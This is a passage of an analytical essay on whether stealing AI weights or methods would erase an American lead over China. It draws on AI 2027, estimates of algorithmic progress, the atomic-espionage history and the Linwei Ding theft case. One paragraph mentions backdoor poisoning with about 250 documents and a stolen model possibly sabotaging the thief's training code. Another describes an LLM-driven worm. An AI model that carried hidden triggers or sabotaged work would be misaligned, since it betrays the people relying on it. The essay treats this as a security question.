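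During those nine months, the thief's best model is on average four and a half months more advanced than it would have been without the theft. That is a real gain, but the theft does not shorten the time the thief's researchers need to match the leader's later models. If the leader finishes its next model a week after the theft, they still need nine months from that day to match it.

This changes if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. Suppose the leader works at *r* times the ordinary human pace and the thief at *s* times that pace. The thief needs 9/*s* months to rediscover the nine months of methods it lacked. In that time, the leader makes another 9*r*/*s* months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, which the thief needs a further 9*r*/*s*² months to match. The table gives examples, again with invented speeds.

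| Leader's speed (*r*) | Thief's speed (*s*) | Time to rediscover the missing methods | Distance to the leader by then, in months of ordinary progress | Time to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 months | 9 | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 months | 9 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 | 27 days | 9 | 27 days |
| 10 | 5 | 54 days | 18 | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 9 months | 90 | 90 months |

The last row shows a thief that has no research model or can't run one. It falls hopelessly behind, which is why a model that speeds up research tenfold would be so valuable to it. When both sides work at ten times the ordinary pace, a nine-month lead shrinks to less than four weeks. The leader is still nine months of ordinary research ahead, but it could no longer, without losing its lead, pause for half a year to study how to control its systems. A thief that works at only half the leader's speed ends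 up further behind in research than before the theft, but it could reach the leader's current position in under four months.

Whether the lead is gone depends on what the leader wanted it for. If the leader wanted time to be careful, most of that time is lost in every row where the thief's research speeds up a lot. But a leader who wanted much better weapons than its opponent may still have them, because the research gap remains and can even grow.

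The table assumes constant speeds, which is unrealistic. The leader's next model will speed up research further, while the thief has to use the stolen one until it can train a better one. This favours the leader, and it is what happens in *AI 2027*.

Limits to progress help a thief catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that research on any one kind of system eventually runs into diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times faster would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. At that speed, a thief who started nine months of human-speed research behind would reach the limits less than three days after the leader. The leader would then have no better methods left to find, and the two would differ only in how many chips they had. If such a limit exists and comes soon, a stolen automated researcher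 could permanently erase a lead in methods.

### How many copies a thief can run

All of this depends on the second premise, that the thief can run the model. For a state, loading the file is the easy part. If a model takes up 3 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, it needs 38 chips to hold it, plus some more for working memory. Needing that many chips would stop most criminals, but *AI 2027* projected in 2025 that China would have the equivalent of 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in mid-2026. One loaded model can also work on many tasks at once, and forecasters who write about "copies" usually mean these parallel streams of work.

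Research needs many copies of a model running at once, but they use a small share of the chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its compute. A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's chips could run 20,000 copies on the same share, which is still a huge research staff. Having fewer copies might not matter much, because extra programmers add little after a certain point. Even OpenBrain's 200,000 copies only speed up its algorithmic progress by a factor of four.

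Experiments are a bigger problem for the thief. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 25 percent of its compute on experiments in June 2027, about four times as much as it uses to run the copies that design them. A thief with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth of the experiments. It can't make up the difference by running fewer copies, because they use so little compute. It also has to train its next model on the same chips. In August 2027, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

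*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, describes a dispute over how much this matters. Sceptics say that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding chips can't speed up research very much. The scenario's team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and the same amount of compute, and most answered "somewhat faster". The team thinks that such small gains would build on each other and lead to superintelligence in about a year.

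That survey answer is weak support for a burst of progress. The disagreement also affects how useful stolen weights would be. If research depends mostly on experiments, a thief with few chips gains little from stealing a model that can do research, and the burst that makes the theft so frightening is also slower. Aschenbrenner's claim that any lead would vanish holds only if clever researchers can do without most experiments. Anyone who believes in a very fast burst on a fixed number of chips should therefore worry more about stolen weights than the sceptics do, even when the thief has few chips.

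China's supply of chips is hard to judge from outside. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that smugglers had brought billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips into the country. The United States had loosened its export controls late in 2025, but the American commerce secretary said China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing prefers to promote its own chip industry, even if that means shortages in the near term. If he is right, China is deliberately accepting a shortage that would also make a stolen model less useful.

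Better software could reduce that handicap. AscendGYM is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems can optimise code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that he expects software like this to help China use its own chips more efficiently and narrow the gap with Western ones. Agent-2 does this job for DeepCent in the scenario. However, the benchmark does not show how much of the gap an AI system could close.

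A thief also has to trust the model. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and he thinks the Chinese government is well aware of such risks. A state that used a stolen model to write its training code could not easily rule out that the model was sabotaging the work, by its maker's design or for some other reason. Checking the code would use some of the time the theft had saved. These risks probably would not stop a government that believed it was losing a race, but they might slow it down.

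### Using a stolen model to hack

Hacking needs far fewer chips than AI research, because the attacker does not have to train anything. Clark describes a computer worm that researchers built as a proof of concept. It takes over machines with graphics chips and uses them to run a language model, which looks for weaknesses in other machines and plans the next attacks. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip. A frontier model needs many more chips per copy, but a state could easily afford to run thousands of copies for hacking.

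A model's usefulness for hacking is also a reason to steal it now, before anyone has automated AI research. Lohn says China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, but the best models now give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, so China could find out what it could do only by stealing it. Lohn also told the commission that AI developers were even more attractive targets because they were holding lists of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities.

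A stolen model loses its value differently when it is used for hacking than when it is used for AI research. Its value for hacking depends on how many faults it can find that defenders haven't fixed yet, and the leader's next model reduces that value only if defenders use it to fix those faults. Lohn points out that a repair can take a long time to reach every system that needs it. An intruder who has used the model to get into a network can also stay there after the model is out of date. A few months with a frontier model might therefore be worth more to an intelligence service than to an AI lab. This is still mostly a forecast, since Lohn considers the danger that AI will greatly increase China's ability to break into networks "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

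He also warns against assuming that China is running the same race as the United States. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, he says, while China wants to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. If so, the length of the lead may matter less to China's leaders than to Americans, and they might steal a model for their hackers or to help their companies undercut American ones. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent hurries after China's leaders change their minds, but the real leaders may not have done so.

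### Where the models of 2026 stand

Today's models fall between GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner thought hardly worth stealing, and a fully automated researcher. Whether stealing them would erase a lead depends on how much they speed up research. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the ordinary pace in early 2026, and Dean expected a twofold speedup by December.

Real models have become better at the tasks that make up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR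 could measure. Anthropic adds that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

Some of that evidence suggests the speed-up is smaller than one would expect from the models' skill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's employees can review it. If writing code took up half of all research time and became ten times faster, research overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

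In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month. The two findings are consistent, since if 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. This is only a rough check, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and Claude may be doing research that nobody would otherwise have done.

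A Chinese lab that stole such a model would gain less than the full speed-up, because it already has models of its own, which Lohn puts about half a year behind the American leaders. On Dean's figures for December 2026, a theft would raise DeepCent's research speed by at most a third, from 1.5 to 2. Stealing one of today's models would give the lab a better product for perhaps half a year and a modest boost to its research, and would give Chinese intelligence services a strong hacking tool. That would temporarily shorten an American lead but hardly erase it. This estimate may not hold for long, because the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

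## Whether stolen methods erase a lead

Stolen weights go out of date, but a rival that learns the leader's methods can apply them to all its later models. In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered the theft of methods the more urgent danger, writing that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive in the race to AGI.

Aschenbrenner argued that better methods had done about as much for AI as larger clusters of chips. While labs published their methods, nobody gained much of a lead from them, and any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. Once the leading labs stopped publishing, he expected their methods to get further and further ahead of everyone else's. He thought American labs would be years ahead by default, and that if they kept their secrets, the lead could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. A spy who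 took the secrets would then help China as much as a cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he guessed that export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

Aschenbrenner also worried that American labs would leak a way past the "data wall." Labs were running out of text to train on, and he believed that beyond this point even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model. American labs were searching for a solution. If they found one and kept it secret, China would be stuck however many chips it had, so the secret's value could not be measured as a multiple of compute. He predicted that without better security, the labs would leak such breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

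Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that a secret worth $100 million can be a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the government for more help.

The price sounds high, but it doesn't imply a long lead. A lab that spends 10 billion dollars on a training run saves 100 million with any method that cuts the compute by 1 percent. If such savings multiply, the lab would need about 230 of them to cut its compute tenfold. (This is an illustration, since Amodei did not explain his figure.)

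Some short secrets are worth far more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models and less for more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow in equal proportion. They published this rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, but it is short enough that a spy could have sent it in a text message. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the correction was worth 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, although they don't know which rule each lab was following.

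### How fast methods improve

The value of a year of secrecy depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates differ widely. The familiar figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training, the initial training on text. The paper assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which leaves out any advantage from secret methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the estimate could be up to nine times too high.

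*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it uses three families of Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family with the same recipe at different sizes, so any difference between them came from compute. The paper estimates that methods contribute a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide mainly because the Llama families give different estimates, with one implying fourfold a year and another twentyfold.

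Their results also suggest that Aschenbrenner's first premise, that methods matter about as much as chips, is reasonable, though the uncertainty is again large. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, or slightly more than half.

The highest figures instead measure how quickly followers catch up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, fits a trend line through the models that used the least compute at each level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The researcher's overall guess was 20-fold.

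Followers can progress faster than the leader because they can distil its model and already know that the goal is possible. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some of the apparent speed may come from developers tuning their models to do well on benchmarks. The estimated yearly gains for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the estimation method is very sensitive to a few unusual models.

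A researcher who worked on both the threefold and the sixfold estimates reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training, though he says it might change from day to day.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (calculated later) |
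| Ho and colleagues | Progress of the most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |

The lower figures can look firmer than they are, because they nearly agree but measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates in which compute or cost halves every six to eight months. One concerns the compute used in training, another is Amodei's guess about the cost of a given capability, and the third comes from the prices of open models.

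### What a year of methods is worth

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from these sources. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a rival whose methods are 12 months old needs three times as much compute to build the same model. To gain a tenfold compute advantage from secrecy, the leader must keep every improvement to itself for about 2.1 years. A hundredfold advantage takes about 4.2 years. Aschenbrenner's range therefore requires either years of nearly complete secrecy or much faster progress in methods.

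To turn this into a lead, suppose that both sides' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The time a rival needs to reach the leader's present position is then:

lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio × methods ratio) ÷ log(15)

If a rival has 12 percent of the leader's compute, the leader has 8.3 times as much. If the rival's methods are also a year old, the leader's combined advantage is 25 times, which puts the rival about 14 months behind. Stealing all the leader's methods would cut that gap by 5 months, to about 9, because the leader would still have more compute.

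Stealing the leader's methods would take a rival with half the leader's compute from 8 months behind to 3, and a rival with equal compute from 5 months behind to level. On these assumptions, stolen methods erase a lead only when the rival has about as many chips as the leader. The table shows how the result changes for the rival with 12 percent of the leader's compute if methods improve at a different rate.

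| Yearly gain from methods | Lead over a rival with year-old methods | Lead over a rival with all the methods | Lead lost to the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 14.7 months | 11.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 3× | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 6× | 13.8 months | 7.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 10× | 13.6 months | 6.5 months | 7.1 months |

The rate hardly affects the lead before the theft, but it does affect the share of that lead that a theft removes. The share is also larger if compute grows more slowly, for example because the leader can't get enough electricity. If compute stopped growing altogether, stealing a year's progress in methods would remove a full year of lead.

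Stealing methods also reduces a lead for longer than stealing weights, which help the thief only until its own researchers can build an equally good model. A thief with the methods stays closer to the leader if its researchers improve them as fast as the leader's do. If they are slower, the gap widens again, and the thief has to steal newer methods to close it.

The model simplifies by assuming that the rival can use a method as soon as it gets it, that the method works as well on a small cluster as on a large one, and that nobody finds it independently. The 12 percent figure is China's share of the world's AI compute in *AI 2027*. A Chinese national project could have much more than 12 percent of a single American company's compute.

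The model probably also overstates the lead. If the compute needed to match a given AI model falls 20-fold a year, as MIRI guesses, and the rival's own compute grows fivefold a year, a rival with 12 percent of the leader's compute would match today's leader in about five and a half months. That is close to Lohn's estimate of a half-year gap between Chinese and American models, and shorter than the nine months the model predicts for a rival that has stolen everything. Chinese labs may have more compute than the illustration assumes, or distillation, published work and their own inventions may make up for the secrets they lack.

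### Finding the method independently

A stolen method helps only until the thief would have found it anyway. Suppose rivals need six months on average to rediscover each of the leader's secrets. The gap in methods then never exceeds six months of progress. If methods improve threefold a year, that gap is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute, or about two and a half months of lead by the same illustrative formula. Even a completely successful theft of methods could not shorten the lead by more than that.

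American labs provide some evidence of how long secrets last. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale, or a little over four months of progress at the usual pace. The models came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which have strong commercial reasons to hide their methods from one another. Aschenbrenner had expected a few labs to be far ahead of the rest. Either researchers in different companies keep having the same ideas or the ideas travel between companies, perhaps with people who change jobs. Espionage would make more difference in the second case, where China might be at a disadvantage simply because fewer of those people move to Chinese companies.

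Chinese labs also invent methods. Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This worried him more than the low cost of its models, which he thought fit the general trend. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts DeepSeek's new form of attention among the larger changes to model architecture in recent years. A rival that makes such discoveries is behind in some methods and ahead in others, and it may need only a few of the leader's secrets.

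This evidence omits methods that only one lab knows, even if they have given it an advantage for years, because outsiders learn about a secret only when somebody rediscovers, publishes or leaks it. The leading models perform similarly, which suggests that no lab has many such secrets, or at least none that outweigh everything else that affects performance.

### Gains that need a large cluster

The illustration also assumes that a method reduces everyone's compute needs by the same factor. To test this assumption, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, with roughly 2 to 29 million weights, and removed later improvements to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Several together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even with generous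 allowances for improvements they could not test, the researchers estimated a total reduction of less than a hundredfold for 2012 to 2023, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put it at 22,000-fold.

Much of the missing progress appeared when the researchers compared architectures at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one word at a time, grew with the amount of compute. The researchers extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was less than the best models used. At that scale, they estimated that the switch to transformers was worth a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling another 3.7. The total progress they could reconstruct was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

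If this reconstruction is right, the growth rates that writers use to value secrets largely reflect these two public ideas, which became more useful as clusters grew. These rates are weak evidence of how much the labs have discovered since they stopped publishing.

A rival with a smaller cluster also gains less from a stolen method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a thief that lacked the compute would gain nothing from further secrets until it had more chips.

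For a state with a large AI industry, the handicap is probably milder. Epoch AI reports that in the small-scale experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when compute rose 30-fold. If that trend held, again as an illustration, a rival with 12 percent of the leader's compute would get about an 11-fold gain from a method that gave the leader 26-fold. That is a considerable loss, but the rival would still very much want the method. Dependence on scale hurts universities and start-ups far more than a country with about a tenth of the leader's compute.

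Espionage may be more attractive because small experiments don't reliably show which methods work at large scale. A method that pays off only in large runs can look useless or even do harm in small ones, so a lab with few chips may discard it. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The leader has already run the large experiments needed to tell which ideas work. Even a stolen list of those ideas, with nothing else, would save a rival with few chips a great deal of compute and time.

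How far these findings apply to current models is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute the researchers extrapolated to, and did not cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Epoch's reviewer adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. The work makes a good case that no single efficiency factor applies to every developer, but it doesn't show how much a Chinese lab would lose by having fewer chips today.

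### Data and skill

Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. At the largest scale they tested, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so a thief who stole only the data or only the recipe would still get most of its benefit.

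If the same holds at the frontier, a lab's advantage would lie partly in software that selects and cleans text and partly in the enormous collections that this software produces, so a few lines of code are not typical of what it has to lose. A spy can explain a filter in conversation but has to copy the collection itself.

Patel and Han caution that large models may need less careful selection of training text, because they have room to absorb mediocre text along with the good. They also think that research on models contributed mainly by making bigger clusters usable. When a run grows to many thousands of chips, memory runs out or training becomes unstable, and much research consists of preventing this. Small experiments show almost none of this research's value, since small models rarely fail in these ways. It may be the most useful thing to steal for a country building its first very large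 clusters.

Written instructions are seldom enough for such work. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer when one common training procedure processed more than 128 examples at a time. Other researchers had found settings that made the same procedure work almost as well as its main competitor. Patel and Han ran into instability when training their version of GPT-3 on one of the text collections. Both teams were working from published research, on models thousands of times smaller than frontier models. A thief with half the documents would have more trouble, and each failed run at frontier scale would cost far more.

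Much of the knowledge that prevents such failures was never written down. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) similarly argued, about training automated AI researchers, that most expertise isn't recorded and that some experts could not explain what they do if they tried. He was concerned that models would have nothing to learn from, but a spy who copies a lab's files would also miss this unrecorded knowledge.

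This protects a lab mainly against thieves who have never trained a large model, and China's leading developers have trained many. Their engineers have their own experience of failed runs and often need only to learn which of several plausible ideas works. Missing know-how is more likely to delay them by weeks or months than to make the stolen method useless.

### A method with no equivalent in chips

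Aschenbrenner's claim about the data wall is the hardest part of his argument to test with efficiency figures, because he claimed that some methods do what no amount of compute could. Kannegieter objected at the time that Aschenbrenner had shown only that people inside the labs were confident of finding a way past the wall, not that one existed.

Reasoning models offer at least a partial way around a shortage of training data, because they train on their own chains of thought and so need less new text. Amodei said in March 2025 that a data shortage had been among his top three candidates for what might stop progress, and that reasoning models had "reasonably well refuted" this concern. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. In the illustration above, a factor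 of ten corresponds to about ten months of lead, twice as much as an ordinary year's improvement in methods. The gain may be larger for problems that older models could not have solved at any size.

Aschenbrenner was right that a single new idea could matter more than years of small improvements, but it is less clear that such an idea would give its owner a long lead. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within four months of OpenAI's first. If anyone can spot an idea in the finished product, stealing it is most valuable before the release, because the rival gains the remaining months of the inventor's development plus the time imitation would have taken. A lab that uses its best systems only internally, and sells nothing that reveals how they work, could keep such an idea to itself for longer and would have more to lose to a spy.

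That situation becomes more likely if AI systems take over AI research, since methods could improve much faster than anyone can install chips. Suppose methods advance as much in a month as they now do in a year, while compute stands still. A rival with all the leader's methods and 12 percent of its compute would be about two months behind rather than nine. This calculation favors the rival because it assumes that both sides' research moves equally fast, although the side with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments.

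It also assumes that better methods keep paying off without more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects this assumption in its extreme case, where even a leap in the quality of algorithms achieves little until the developer has the compute to exploit it. Epoch's reviewer expects compute to limit such rapid progress, but he still sees about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain from better methods and data within one year. If that happened, nearly the whole American lead would consist of methods a few weeks old, and a spy with continuing access could steal most of it. If compute does limit progress, a rival that had copied every American method would still need the chips to exploit them.

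## What known leaks have done to leads

Historians have studied the theft of atomic secrets for decades, using both American and Soviet sources, and can say roughly how much time it saved the Soviet Union. Nobody can do that yet for AI, so writers who fear a race with China often use the atomic bomb as their model. Aschenbrenner's main example, however, is a secret that physicists kept.

### Fermi's graphite

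A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, so that they split more uranium atoms. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work. Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned hardest for secrecy, asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg mismeasured the same property and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. According to *Situational Awareness*, the Germans had no American figures to check his against, so they chose heavy water instead, and that choice doomed their bomb project.

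Some historians think the mistake mattered much less. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army office in charge that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The officials accepted that very pure graphite might work but thought it would cost too much to make, while a plant in occupied Norway already produced heavy water. If Walker is right, Germany chose heavy water because of cost, and having Fermi's figures would have changed little.

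Heavy water also worked, and an American reactor that used it started up in 1944. The Germans never had enough of it, partly because saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that made it. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the project. The United States spent about 2 billion dollars on its own project and employed more than 100,000 people. Graphite might have given the Germans a working reactor, which they still lacked in 1945, but they would then have needed an industry to turn its products into a bomb, and they had not begun to build one.

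Secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

### What Soviet spies saved

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested the following month. Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the American test.

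A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet project at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), puts the saving at one to two years and thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. This is plausible because in September 1951 Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb, though by then they had also learned from building the copy. On Holloway's estimate, the American lead would have lasted five to six years without espionage instead of just over four, so espionage shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

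The Soviet bomb required uranium, which spies could not supply. The Soviet Union had little in 1945, which is partly why General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought a Soviet bomb might take 20 years. Soviet teams then found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, reportedly said that this find alone had saved about a year, which is close to the lower estimate of the time saved by all the espionage. The reactor that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did not start until the summer of 1948, and the bomb could not be tested until the reactor had made enough, however good the design was.

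Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief in charge of the Soviet bomb project, suspected that the stolen intelligence might be disinformation. He let few scientists see it and used it to check their work, so they repeated many experiments that the Americans had already done. His suspicion had some basis, since the hydrogen bomb ideas that Fuchs passed on were for a design that did not work.

In the AI race, chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. As an illustration, not a forecast, a nine-month AI lead would shrink by two or three months if espionage removed the same share of it as it did of the atomic lead. But an atomic bomb project has an end point. The design that Fuchs described in 1945 could still destroy a city in 1949, whereas an AI method from four years ago is mostly of historical interest. A state that spies on AI labs would therefore have to keep doing so to stay close. China would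 also start from a stronger position than the Soviet Union, because its labs already build good models.

### Linwei Ding's files

The best-documented theft of AI technology for use in China was by Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to write software that made graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres. His job entitled him to see much of what he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from May 2022 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He continued for almost a year, although Google logged file transfers and monitored data that left its network.

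The files described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its machines built around another company's chips, a custom network card and the software that organises thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. The government considered 105 of the documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

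As far as the charges show, Ding did not take model weights or a training recipe. Some of the software would count as a method in the broad sense used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because it makes large AI systems more efficient. It could help a company building its first very large cluster. The chip designs would have been harder to use, since a start-up could not easily have made such chips.

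Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told a company chat group that they had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

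Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. In December 2023, it noticed new uploads that he had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office door so that he seemed to be in California. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Aschenbrenner concludes that Ding got caught only because he was careless in other ways.

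A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended the relevant uploads to benefit the Chinese government when he made them. Prosecutors had evidence that, months after the uploads, Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies. In December 2023, for instance, he prepared an application to a government talent programme, and a Zhisuan memo listed state agencies and universities as possible customers. In his ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

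Even if the original verdict had stood, it would not have shown that Chinese intelligence ran the operation. Chhabria had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News also reported, that a charge of economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit one. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the government proved the theft but not a connection to a state.

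On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the usual range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought this too lenient. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

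On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned the start-up programme MiraclePlus, three firms linked to it, and Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but prosecutors say Ding signed an agreement that gave an affiliated company 7 percent of Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

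No public evidence suggests that the files reached a leading Chinese developer or that Zhisuan trained a notable model with them, so the theft's known effect on the American lead is close to zero. But it shows how much one employee with no special skill in spying could take from a company that, in Aschenbrenner's view, probably had the best security of any AI lab.

### OpenAI's discussion forum and later cases

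The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

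The hacker stole methods, or at least discussions of them, and nobody has shown that a state was involved. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the hacker learned. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He has linked his dismissal to the memo, but the company disputes this.

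Weights have leaked too, but espionage played little part in the best-known cases. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The LLaMA leak gave thousands of developers a model to experiment with, and they soon built cheap chatbots from it. The leak had little effect on the lead at the frontier, because LLaMA was weaker than OpenAI's best model and Meta released its successor to almost everyone in July 2023.

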